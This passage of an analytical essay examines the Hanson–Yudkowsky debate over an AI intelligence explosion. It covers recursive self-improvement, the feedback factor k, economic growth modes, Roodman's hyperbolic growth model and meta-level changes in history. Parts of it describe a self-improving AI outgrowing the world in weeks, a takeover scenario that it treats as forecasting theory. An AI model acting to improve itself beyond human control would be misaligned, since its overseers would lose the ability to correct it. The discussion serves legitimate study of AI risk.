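neutrons, counting itself. With a k of 0.9994, the total is about 1,667, so the radiation climbs and then levels off. Fermi's team saw it do this several times on 2 December as they drew out the last control rod, a little further each time. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and k rose to 1.0006. Above 1 the sum has no limit. The radiation doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for a 16,000-fold increase. The two values of k differ by about a tenth of one percent.

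Yudkowsky applied k loosely to an AI, using it to mean the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. He acknowledged that the comparison with uranium is inexact. The reactor repeats the same step because neutrons are all alike, but an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find new improvements, and k may fall as the easy ones run out.

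An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes many different problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is calculus, which made many physics problems much easier. Natural selection has no real equivalent, because it only tries small changes to what already exists. The closest thing he could find was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. When it first evolved, it could make many more kinds of protein than cells needed. Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, and there are probably many small ones and only a few large ones.

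Cascades, cycles and insights all occur in human history. Yudkowsky thought an AI would also do something that neither people nor natural selection had been able to do on any scale.

### Folding the graph

That addition is *recursion*, which happens when a system tries to redesign the algorithms it thinks with. Yudkowsky explains what is new about it with the example of building a bridge. The engineer needs facts about gravity and steel, which people discovered using the methods of science. They worked out those methods with their brains, which natural selection produced. The bridge doesn't improve natural selection or the engineer's brain.

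Suppose a programmer asks an advanced AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The task resembles designing a bridge, except that if the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one and use it for all its later work, including its next attempt to improve itself. Some things, such as the laws of physics, would remain fixed, but the part of the system that does the designing would not be protected from change.

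In chapter 11, Yudkowsky complains that Hanson plotted what people had produced against time, when he should have plotted it against the optimization power that went into producing it. The two graphs look much alike as long as brains or natural selection supply that power at a fairly constant rate. But if a system can use its products to increase its own optimization power, the input grows too, and the graph over time takes on a completely different shape. Yudkowsky calls this folding the graph in on itself.

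His simplest illustration is a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. This is the straight line y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the payments grow along with the investment:

dy/dt = m·y

Here m is the interest rate, and the solution starting from y = 1 is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). If the bond cost $100 and interest rates stayed the same, the investor who spent the interest would have received $300 after 30 years and would still own the bond. The one who reinvested every payment would own bonds worth about $1,745.

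The world economy has grown exponentially for a long time without an intelligence explosion, so compound interest alone does not produce one. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with his reading of history. In his account, fairly constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and fairly constant brains had then increased knowledge and technology exponentially, or a little faster. He inferred that brains that improve along with their technology should do considerably better. He mentioned the equation dy/dt = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in a finite time, though he did not expect a real AI to follow it literally.

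The process can also die out. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. Yudkowsky supposes that this makes the compiler 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more improvements on the next run. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. Each new gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

A more ambitious attempt was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb and could revise them, including the ones it used for revising rules. EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it eventually stopped finding useful changes to itself, even with Lenat helping it weed out bad rules.

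Yudkowsky expected the folded graph to be either "flat or FOOM". He thought a young AI, like EURISKO, would make little progress on its own, and its programmers would do most of the work of improving it. Eventually, each improvement it made would lead to more than one other, and it would far surpass everything else within weeks or hours. Progress would seem gradual to people only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Yudkowsky called this possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

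Yudkowsky addressed the objection that each step up in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the one before. He answered that natural selection had not shown this pattern on the way to humans, since the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that the trend might change just beyond the human level, or that intelligent redesign might run into diminishing returns that blind evolution had not.

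Yudkowsky's keyhole, the range of feedback strengths between stalling and exploding, may also be wider than he thought. Suppose that dy/dt = y^p, where y is the system's ability and starts at 1, and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. If p is 2, y becomes infinite at time 1. If p is 1, y grows exponentially. But if p is 1/2, then y = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 121 at time 20 and keeps rising without limit, though at an ever smaller percentage rate. Diminishing returns need not be so severe that progress stops, as it did when the compiler and EURISKO ran out of improvements they could find.

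In a postscript to chapter 33, Yudkowsky himself took back one of his premises, that knowledge grows exponentially, because he was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before then. He was more confident that the production of goods had grown exponentially, but that measures quantity, which he had argued was not what mattered.

Yudkowsky did not expect every new kind of intelligence to produce an explosion. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years, because the drugs would alter the brain only slightly. He objected to forecasting the same doubling time, one month, for both such drugs and a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that his forecast was an estimate made without knowing what the next innovation would be, and that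 he had never claimed the rate would be the same for every innovation.

### What kind of forecast this was

Yudkowsky did not intend the story of the first replicator as an outside view, although it looks like one with a single case in its reference class. In a comment to Hanson in June 2008, he called it an analogy that he used only for illustration, and said that "nothing quantitative follows from it". He thought it could at most help people understand what a break with history is. In November, he repeated that he was comparing only the size of the two events.

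Yudkowsky already held this view of analogies in 2005, when he wrote in a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that an outside view is something you can get from a statistical paper or an expert who knows what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. He called picking analogies to support an argument "a whole different ballgame". In 2008 he argued against Hanson's outside view in a parable in which Plato insists that outside views always win. Hanson objected in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never said this, and that inside and outside views are typically of about equal value.

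In chapter 5, Yudkowsky explains when he would use each kind of reasoning. If you can predict every part of a problem precisely, you can calculate an unprecedented outcome, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. If the problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view is better. For something new, with different causes, he recommends the *weak inside view*, which means reasoning about those causes but drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where one side has much stronger support. He says progress should speed up if engineers could think a million times faster, but he doesn't say by how much or whether the growth would still be exponential.

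Hanson asked what evidence supported Yudkowsky's concepts if he could not connect them usefully to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that the evidence he needed depended on how much weight he put on the concepts. Forecasting the next doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but he said he was asking easy questions, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, or whether the curves fall into the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. The second question is much harder than the first, because the answer depends on how soon an AI would run out of improvements it could find, which Yudkowsky had no way to measure.

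## Whether the growth transitions form a pattern that can be extended

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week to every month depends on past growth transitions forming a series and on the next one belonging to it. In chapter 5 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky asks why these transitions occurred, why they resembled each other, and whether the same causes still operate. He thinks extending the line without those answers is interesting, but that nobody should be surprised if the extrapolation fails. House prices, for example, rose for a long time and then fell, without even a great change in the underlying causes.

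### What might cause the transitions

Hanson had a partial answer to the first question. In his growth-modes paper, he suggested that a new mode starts as a small part of the old economy and keeps growing at its own fast rate until it makes up most of the economy. He therefore looked for something that had grown at industrial speed before industry took over. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that industrial growth came from networks of specialists who share knowledge in their own subjects. Farming knowledge had spread more simply, as seeds and tools passed from place to place.

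The same clue would help little in spotting the next mode. An activity that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows several million-fold in a year, so it would be too small to notice until just before it transformed the economy.

The economist David Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Hanson's formula, taken literally, implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago. An industrial sector that doubles every 15 years would have doubled about 133,000 times since then, so it must have begun as an unimaginably small fraction of one person's work. The formula may describe the record well, but it can't be a literal account of how industry arose.

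Hanson's other idea, that a new mode needs an economy of a certain size, avoids this problem, but it explains only when a transition comes. It doesn't explain why growth would speed up 60-fold or 250-fold instead of fivefold, so Yudkowsky's second question remains open. The forecast of the next doubling time depends on the speedups being similar in size.

Hanson had also tried starting from the causes of growth. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) describes two possible modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits how much they invest. In a fast mode, investment would be so profitable that only the world's wealth would limit it. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a switch in about a century and a half. His online message about growth modes, from the same month, June 1998, had suggested a new mode within about 50 years. The dates differ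 because of the theory he used to interpret the past.

### Two or three jumps in different units

Hunting, farming and industry provide only two jumps, which reveal little about the size of the next. Suppose that speed-ups vary randomly around a typical ratio, with their logarithms following a bell curve. Then, given past speed-ups of 250 and 60, the next should fall between about 3 and 5,500 with 80% probability (an 80% *prediction interval*). The present doubling time of 15 years would shrink to between five and a half years and one day. Hanson's estimate of a week to a month lies inside this range, but two jumps are too few to narrow the range to it.

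The three speed-ups from Hanson's preferred fit (152, 246 and 144) give a much narrower interval, from about 7 to 25 days. But most of this apparent precision comes from the two least secure numbers, 152 and 144. Only the 246, for the change from hunting to farming, compares two eras that people have lived through and that Hanson measured in the same units. The 152 compares human output with the size of animal brains, which Hanson said was not directly comparable. The 144 depends on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached.

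The quantity that grows also changes along the series, from the size of the largest brain (or of the universe itself, in the still earlier era Hanson suggested in IEEE Spectrum) to population, and then to the value of everything people produce. Population is a fair stand-in for output while most people live near subsistence, but brain size has no similar link to either. Hanson used the volume of the largest brain, which doubled every 34 million years. If he had used brain size relative to body size, which doubled every 50 million, the first speed-up would have been by a factor of 223 instead of 152.

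Brad DeLong, in *The false calm before steam*, shows that there is no obvious measure even for human history. To build an index of technology, DeLong, whose estimates Hanson used, multiplied income per person by the square root of population. Multiplying by population itself would give total output, and leaving population out would give income per person. He said he would not insist on the square root, but asked whether anyone had a better idea.

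His index would make Hanson's last jump, from farming to industry, larger. If income stays at subsistence, the index grows half as fast as population, so it doubles about every 1,800 years under farming. If, for illustration, population grows 1.5% a year under industry and income per person grows 3.2%, output doubles in about 15 years and the index in about 17.5. Growth then speeds up about 100-fold measured by the index, compared with 60-fold measured by output. If growth were measured by income per person alone, the farming era would have almost no growth to compare with.

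The oldest figures are a more serious weakness. Hanson's hunting era rests on two population estimates. The first, about 10,000 people at 2 million BC, is based on genetic evidence. The second, half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper on how many members of the genus *Homo* have ever lived, and Hanson entered it at 750,000 BC. The anthropologists who supplied the first estimate and accepted the second had said only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period, which is a much weaker claim than that they had found it.

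DeLong's economic history course page, *WEEK 2* (2026), starts with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago. He may be counting only the ancestors of people alive today, so the two figures need not conflict. But if the human economy began from that point and reached 4 million people 10,000 years ago, the hunter population doubled about every 7,500 years. The farming economy would then have grown about eight times as fast, rather than 250 times. Another eightfold speed-up today would cut the doubling time to slightly under two years.

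Hanson's selection of cases is also a problem, because his series contains only innovations that changed the growth rate enough to show up in very coarse data. A doubling of the growth rate for a few centuries around 3000 BC would leave hardly a trace in these estimates. The jumps in the series are all large partly because small ones would be invisible. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks, even if the jumps are real. In 1947 the French philosopher François Meyer, whom Roodman cites, chose four quite different upswings, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between them shrink by a factor of about two and a half at each step, which is just as neat a pattern, and it puts the next upswing around 2010.

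Anyone who refuses to extend the series and expects 15-year doublings to continue is still extrapolating, and from a single era. Hanson also said, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Outside view as conversation-halter*, that his responses to Yudkowsky had consisted of a lot more than projecting a new jump from the last three.

### Predicting industry from farming

One way to test the method is to apply it to the industrial revolution. A forecaster in 1700 with Hanson's figures would have known of one jump, from hunting to farming, and could have assumed that the next would be like it. The table compares the resulting forecasts with what happened, taking "a few millennia", Hanson's figure for the length of the farming revolution, to mean 3,000 years.

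| Forecast | Reasoning | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under industry | 900 years divided by 250 | 3.6 years | about 15 years |
| Length of the transition | same share of the old doubling time as before (about 1.2%) | about 11 years | a few centuries |
| Date, if farming began 10,000 years ago | nine doublings, as under hunting | about AD 100 | about AD 1800 |
| Date, if farming took over around 4900 BC | nine doublings, as under hunting | about AD 3200 | about AD 1800 |

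The forecast of the doubling time is wrong by a factor of about four, but a forecast of no change would have been 900 years, which is wrong by a factor of 60. Even a crude extrapolation would have given people in 1700 reason to think that growth might become far faster, when nothing in their own experience suggested it. Hanson's preferred fit is more accurate. It predicts a doubling time of 3.7 years, compared with its own estimate of 6.3, but that estimate assumes that the transition to industry is only half finished.

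The other forecasts are less accurate. The change to industry took perhaps 25 times as long as the change to farming would have suggested. The two predicted dates are about 3,000 years apart because it is hard to say when farming began. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* describes how villagers at Abu Hureyra in Syria grew cereals while almost everyone else still foraged, and how foraging societies survived until quite recently in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia. A forecaster who starts from the first farms would therefore get a very different answer from one who starts from when farmers dominated the world total.

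The test supports Hanson's broad claim that growth can jump by a large factor. It gives much less support to his estimate of "a week to a month", because an error as large as the one in the first row would turn one month into four months or one week.

### One forecast for an unknown innovation

Yudkowsky objected to forecasting the same one-month doubling time for mild IQ drugs and for a self-improving AI, and his objection would stand even if the series of growth transitions were sound. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, since he made it without knowing which innovation would come next, and that he was rather uncertain which innovations would lead to which growth rates.

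Suppose someone thinks the drugs and the AI are equally likely to come next, and expects the economy to double every seven years with the drugs and every week with the AI. Their unconditional forecast is an even split between seven years and one week. No single figure in between, such as one month, describes what they expect, and the split disappears as soon as either invention arrives. Hanson's reply is therefore correct, but his estimate applies only to someone who knows that a transition is coming and doesn't know its cause, whereas Yudkowsky was asking about one particular cause.

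The drugs are an imperfect example for Yudkowsky as well. He guessed they would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to seven, only a twofold speed-up. Hanson would not have counted that as a new growth mode, so his forecast would not have applied to it. A better example would pair the self-improving AI with another innovation that could plausibly speed up growth 60-fold, such as brain emulation. That is Hanson's own candidate, and his economic argument for fast growth is largely about cheap copies of human-level workers.

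Hanson added that their forecasts did not yet obviously conflict, because neither had claimed that full artificial intelligence would be the next big innovation. Emulations could bring monthly doublings first, and a self-improving AI could then bring something faster. But if the AI came first, they would expect very different things. Under Yudkowsky's post, *Optimization and the singularity*, a reader asked what he would say if somebody built an AI without safeguards, it did no major harm, and Hanson turned out to be right about the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he would not call Hanson lucky, because he had a model that made this outcome too improbable. He had offered no growth rate, but he accepted that a growth rate could count heavily against his view.

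### A smooth curve through the same data

The main rival to Hanson's series has no separate modes. In this account, growth has been speeding up all along, because a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. The equation Roodman uses, without its random part, is

growth rate = s·yᴮ

Here y is the size of the economy or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. If B is 0, size doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles.

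If B is above 0, y becomes infinite at a definite date. At Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 9.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years. The philosopher Toby Ord explains that mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and that futurists adopted the word. Hanson instead used it for a switch from one exponential to a faster one, neither of which ever becomes infinite.

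In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population did not stay on the curve. The average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a firmer basis in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. Better ideas produce more food, which makes people richer. Under the conditions that Thomas Malthus described, they then have more surviving children until income returns to subsistence, and the larger population has ideas even faster. Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years, and by Roodman's account he estimated B at 1.22 for the period up to 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical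 economic growth trends* reports a relationship equivalent to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

Roodman's main improvement was to include chance in his model. He treated history as one of many possible paths, including some where an epidemic or a change in climate delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Most of the historical figures for gross world product fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions from earlier figures. In the model's projection from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

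That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right and stays right. Roodman took the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He did not expect infinite output, which the laws of physics rule out, but he thought output could rise enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on.

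His study of growth theory supports the same conclusion. If all the inputs to production, including people and technology, depend on past output, steady growth hardly ever occurs, and the economy either shrinks or grows faster and faster. He ran two simulations, starting every input except population at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also finds that standard theories need a very exact balance to produce steady exponential growth, and that observations of individual firms and products do not support it. Hanson treats steady growth within each era as normal and looks for the causes of the jumps, but on these theories the steady periods need explaining too.

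Hanson's sum of exponentials had fitted the record much more closely than a hyperbola, the kind of curve this equation produces. But his sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so it should fit better. Both accounts also describe growth that accelerates over the long run. As Roodman points out, if Hanson's modes kept arriving, each after a similar amount of growth and each much faster than the last, output would also head for infinity in finite time. The accounts differ over growth within each era. Hanson's implies that the growth rate was roughly constant between 4000 BC and AD 1500, while Roodman's implies that it rose slowly.

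The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted in 2020 that data on the distant past were good enough to settle such questions. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, he examined the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history before the twentieth century. A commenter there, evidently Roodman, objected that "proportional" was too precise because it fixes B at 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0.

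The way researchers built the estimates supports Garfinkel's doubts. DeLong inferred ancient income per person partly from population growth. A burst of population growth therefore also raises the estimate of output, which builds in some of the link between size and growth that Kremer and Roodman were looking for. Hanson noted that the main errors in his fit came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The farming economy took about 900 years to double, so a gentle acceleration would be very hard to distinguish from these fluctuations. Two exponentials joined at a convenient date can also fit data from a process that speeds up smoothly but irregularly. The ancient record shows that growth became much faster in the long run, but it probably can't show whether this happened in steps.

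A third way to read the data is as a series of straight lines. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, the output people get from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same across countries and periods. Philippon's lines become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930, giving three breaks in a period where Hanson's preferred fit has one. This does not refute Hanson, because productivity is not total output, but it shows that the number of transitions depends on the curve one expects between them.

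### Growth since 2000, and falling population

In the years after Hanson's paper, world output grew more slowly than either of his models or Roodman's implies. Roodman reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Over those 19 years, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies growth by a factor of about 2.4. The version he preferred implies 2.7, because in it growth keeps accelerating toward a 6.3-year doubling time. Without random shocks, Roodman's model with a B of 0.55 and an explosion in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. These comparisons are rough because Hanson and Roodman used different estimates of output.

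This counts more against smooth acceleration than against a future jump. Smooth acceleration should be visible in current growth, whereas Hanson's next growth mode could begin after decades of ordinary growth. In *Modeling the human trajectory*, a Coefficient Giving essay about his own paper, Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. But a theory that allows any amount of ordinary growth before the jump is hard to test.

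Models of AI have revived the question of whether growth could approach infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest, because the *generation time* would have to approach zero rapidly. This is the time it takes to complete one round of the feedback loop, for example from better AI to better research to better AI again. In Kremer's account the loop runs through human births, and people cannot raise children in a month however rich they become. A loop of machines could be much shorter, but every round would still take some time. The paper also identifies a neglected middle possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

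Hanson has since come to think that a falling population may stall innovation before any new growth mode arrives. This is consistent with his earlier suggestion that a larger economy makes more attempts and so has more chances to find a new mode, since an economy that shrinks with its population would make fewer. Roodman's figures show that the slowdown in population growth is well under way. In the United States, it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and even the United Nations' high projection has world population growth falling from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100.

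Falling birth rates also bear on Yudkowsky's third question, whether the same causes still operate. For most of history, rising wealth soon led to a larger population, and more people produced more ideas. Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have grown richer while having fewer children, so the first link in this feedback loop has weakened or even reversed. Machines that could do the work of researchers would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. Without such machines, the past transitions would be a poor guide to the next century, since they all happened while the human population was growing.

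## Whether changes in optimization explain the historical record

Hanson's growth series gives the dates and sizes of past speed-ups but not their causes. Yudkowsky proposed a cause in June 2008, writing that a few changes, such as sex and science, had altered the process of optimization itself, and that after each of them "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson replied the same day in the post "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", which is chapter 12 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. He reasoned that if changes of this kind cause speed-ups, the largest speed-ups in the record should coincide with the deepest changes.

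### Three levels of innovation

Hanson took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth, with the most powerful at the top:

1. A new dominant optimization process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or a full AI.
2. An improvement to the meta level of an existing process. Hanson listed cells and sex for natural selection, and writing and science for human brains.
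3. An object-level innovation that opens the way to others.

If this ranking is right, growth should have sped up most when natural selection began and when human culture began. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller increases, and everything else even smaller ones. Hanson noted that Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for the ranking, and so turned to history.

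Yudkowsky had never written down such a list, and he felt "perhaps a bit overinterpreted". He later praised Hanson for trying to derive testable predictions from his ideas, something he had not thought to do himself. But Hanson had good grounds for his reading, because Yudkowsky had credited meta-level changes with starting new epochs in the history of life.

### Five events in the fossil record

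For the early history of life, Hanson used a list of the main dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), simple cells joined in threads (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), cells with a nucleus that reproduce sexually (1.1) and animals (0.6). He put perhaps two of the five, presumably cells and sex, at the second level of the ranking and none at the first. The beginning of human culture, which should stand out, is far less noticeable in the rocks. Hanson allowed for the poor fossil record and concluded only that it does not strongly support the ranking.

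Even that overstates the test's value, because a list of this kind was almost certain to omit both first-level events. The first self-copying molecules left no fossils, and human culture is very recent and changed bodies little. The list also gives the dates of new forms of life, but not how fast anything improved before or after them.

Another test is the length of the gaps between the events, which are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years. The two shortest follow cells and sex, as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But this would happen one time in six if the gaps fell in random order, so it is hardly evidence for him either.

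### Farming and writing

Hanson thought the data on humans, farming and industry allowed a clearer test. He said he knew too little about the first humans to comment on what caused their rise, so he concentrated on farming and industry.

If farming had to come from a second-level change, writing was the obvious candidate. Hanson found this implausible, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming. He thought people had gradually learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live off the land near one place. He also said that writing and farming had appeared at roughly the same time. That overstates the case for writing, since the earliest known writing dates from shortly before 3000 BC, about five thousand years after the first farms.

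Yudkowsky did not defend writing as the cause. Farming had not even crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations, and when he tried to fit it into his account, he described five steps:

1. Evolution gives humans language, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to plan far ahead.
2. People discover that sowing seeds makes plants grow, see that this could help them six months later, and tell their friends and children.
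3. In some areas, a hundred times as many poorly fed farmers replace well-fed hunter-gatherers. Many more people are now looking for improvements, though hunger may make each of them slightly worse at it.
4. Farmers begin to produce a surplus. Tax collectors take it, and governments, cities and specialized professions follow.
5. People in the cities invent writing.

Yudkowsky thought the discovery of sowing had no direct significance for optimization. He thought the larger population might have affected the meta level, but only after people had taken up farming. Farming is a clear exception to the three-level ranking because, by Yudkowsky's account, it began with an object-level trick, yet by Hanson's figures it sped up growth about 250-fold, more than industry did.

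### Science and industry

The rise of industry fit Yudkowsky's argument better, because he had named science as a meta-level change. Hanson objected that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places and was not particularly useful by itself. He instead attributed the rise of industry to networks of specialists, which he thought could not form until the farming economy had reached a certain size and density.

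Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, gives science a larger role. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarizes his explanation of sustained growth, for which he received half of the 2025 economics prize. Mokyr distinguishes *prescriptive knowledge*, such as a recipe or drawing that tells people how to make something work, from *propositional knowledge*, which explains why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors relied mostly on prescriptive knowledge. Without knowing why something worked, they found it hard to build on, and some wasted their efforts on alchemy or perpetual-motion machines. Incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between the early 14th and early 18th centuries, despite inventions as important as the printing press.

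During the 16th and 17th centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. Scientific explanations and practical techniques then started to improve each other. Insights into air pressure and vacuums, for example, helped engineers improve the steam engine. The new scientific methods are close to what Yudkowsky meant by a meta-level change, since they gave people a better way of looking for improvements. But Mokyr thinks growth also needed a society open to change and enough skilled people to turn designs into products. He argues that sustained growth began in Britain because it had so many capable artisans and engineers.

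Artisans may have mattered more than science, at least at first. Ó Gráda (2014) reports in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* that about half of eighty prominent inventors had connections to the Enlightenment. But Mokyr and Ralf Meisenzahl studied 759 less famous people who improved existing inventions or put them to use. Fewer than a quarter of these had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship, and only one in seven belonged to a learned society.

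Improvers' links to science varied greatly by industry. Before 1800, 2 of the 124 improvers in textiles (under 2%) became members of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, compared with 31 of 73 instrument-makers (42%). Textiles made up about half of British industrial output throughout the 18th century. Steam power had the strongest links to science, but it contributed very little to economic growth before the early 19th century.

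*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda 2023) compares growth across English counties between the 1760s and 1830s. Industry grew in places that began with low wages and strong mechanical skills, while literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little of the growth. Mokyr co-wrote the paper, so it does not come from a camp opposed to him. In the published version of his essay, Ó Gráda (2016) still calls the role of science contested, because textiles and steam support opposite conclusions.

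The evidence from the first decades of industry favours Hanson's doubts. Science is a more plausible explanation for why growth later continued instead of fading as it had after earlier inventions. But Hanson's own explanation also partly supports Yudkowsky, because a network of specialists who share what they learn is a new way of finding improvements and could easily count as a meta-level change. Both men's explanations are compatible with the rise of industry, so it is a poor test of the ranking.

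### Hanson's rejoinder

After reading the five steps, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was really not claiming that meta-level changes had caused past speed-ups. If those changes had not caused them, Hanson asked, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?"

This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky, because he forecasts an AI that rewrites itself and outgrows the rest of the world in weeks, which would show up in any measure of output. If changes to the meta level have effects like that, at least some of the earlier ones should be plainly visible in the historical record. If their effects are too subtle to find there, history provides no reason to expect a dramatic effect from the next one. Farming adds to the difficulty, since growth apparently sped up enormously without a meta-level change to start it.

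A reader commenting on a LessWrong rerun of Hanson's post *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* suggested that deeper changes take longer to show. Suppose one change adds 1 unit a year to output. A deeper change makes the yearly addition grow by 1 unit a year, so after *t* years it has added *t*²/2 units. After a tenth of a year, the shallow change has added 0.1 units and the deep one only 0.005, but after ten years the totals are 10 and 50.

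A delay of this kind would fit Mokyr's account, in which the Scientific Revolution came well before sustained growth. But unless the theory specifies the length of the delay, its defenders can credit almost any speed-up to an earlier meta-level change. Appealing to a delay would also be awkward for Yudkowsky, who expected an AI's improvements to take effect very quickly.

### Better wolves, fewer wolves

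Yudkowsky answered on 21 November 2008 in two posts that became chapters 13 and 14. In "Observing Optimization" he questioned whether Hanson was measuring the right thing. He asked readers to imagine a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and is 20% better at hunting. The new wolves outcompete the old ones, but a fixed supply of prey will support about 9% fewer of them. Anyone who judged evolution by the number of wolves would think evolution had gone backward.

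Human inventions can have the same effect. Better weapons may leave the population unchanged or even reduce it. In a very competitive industry, a machine that cuts costs by 30% may bring its buyers no lasting profit, because every competitor buys one too and customers get the benefit through lower prices.

Yudkowsky would rather have measured how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He also expected sex to raise how much biological complexity a species can maintain, but he admitted that complexity is hard to measure. The biologist George Williams had pointed to the liver fluke, a parasite that takes several different forms as it passes through a snail and a sheep. By one standard its life cycle is far more complex than a frog's, yet few people would call the fluke more advanced.

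The wolf example is more convincing for animals than for people. Wolves cannot increase the supply of prey by hunting better, but farmers increased the supply of food, and for most of history the human population grew as a result. Population therefore tracks technology fairly well over long periods. The example gives Yudkowsky a good reason to distrust the fossil test, but a weaker one to set aside Hanson's figures for farming and industry.

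### Cells, DNA and sex

In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky analyzed the fossil events using his three components of optimization speed: slope (how many good improvements are nearby), resources and efficiency. The table adds DNA, which was not on Hanson's list. Sex fits under efficiency because Yudkowsky expected efficiency to depend on how the optimizer works, though he did not label sex as an efficiency gain himself.

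| Event | Billion years ago | Main effect | Meta-level change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3.8 | Steeper slope | A matter of taste |
| DNA | not listed | Steeper slope and more accurate copying | At least partly |
| Threads of simple cells | 3.5 | None worth discussing | No |
| Cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | None worth discussing | No |
| Sex | 1.1 | Greater efficiency | Yes, the clearest case |
| Animals | 0.6 | Steeper slope | No |

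A cell encloses a set of genes and chemicals in a single boundary, so they survive or die together. A chemical that does useful work then benefits its own group instead of drifting away and benefiting competing groups. Chemicals can also specialize, which makes many new designs possible. DNA separated the storage of information from the work of the cell, so a molecule with a useful shape no longer also had to be easy to copy. DNA also carries information more accurately, so organisms could store more information.

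Animals came from another large improvement in slope. Their cells share the same genes but develop into different types, which makes many new bodies possible without changing how selection works. The table omits resources, but they rise whenever an adaptation lets the same environment support a larger population.

Yudkowsky dismissed the threads of simple cells and the cells with a nucleus, writing "Meh, so what". Dismissing cells with a nucleus is surprising, since every animal, plant and fungus consists of them. He also considered whether anything that opened up as many new designs as DNA did should count as a meta-level change. That would make the theory almost impossible to test, because an innovation could count as meta-level by having a large effect.

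He rejected the three-level ranking outright. He wrote that meta-level changes are rare, so most of what people see in the historical record comes from object-level innovations, some of them huge, opening the way to others.

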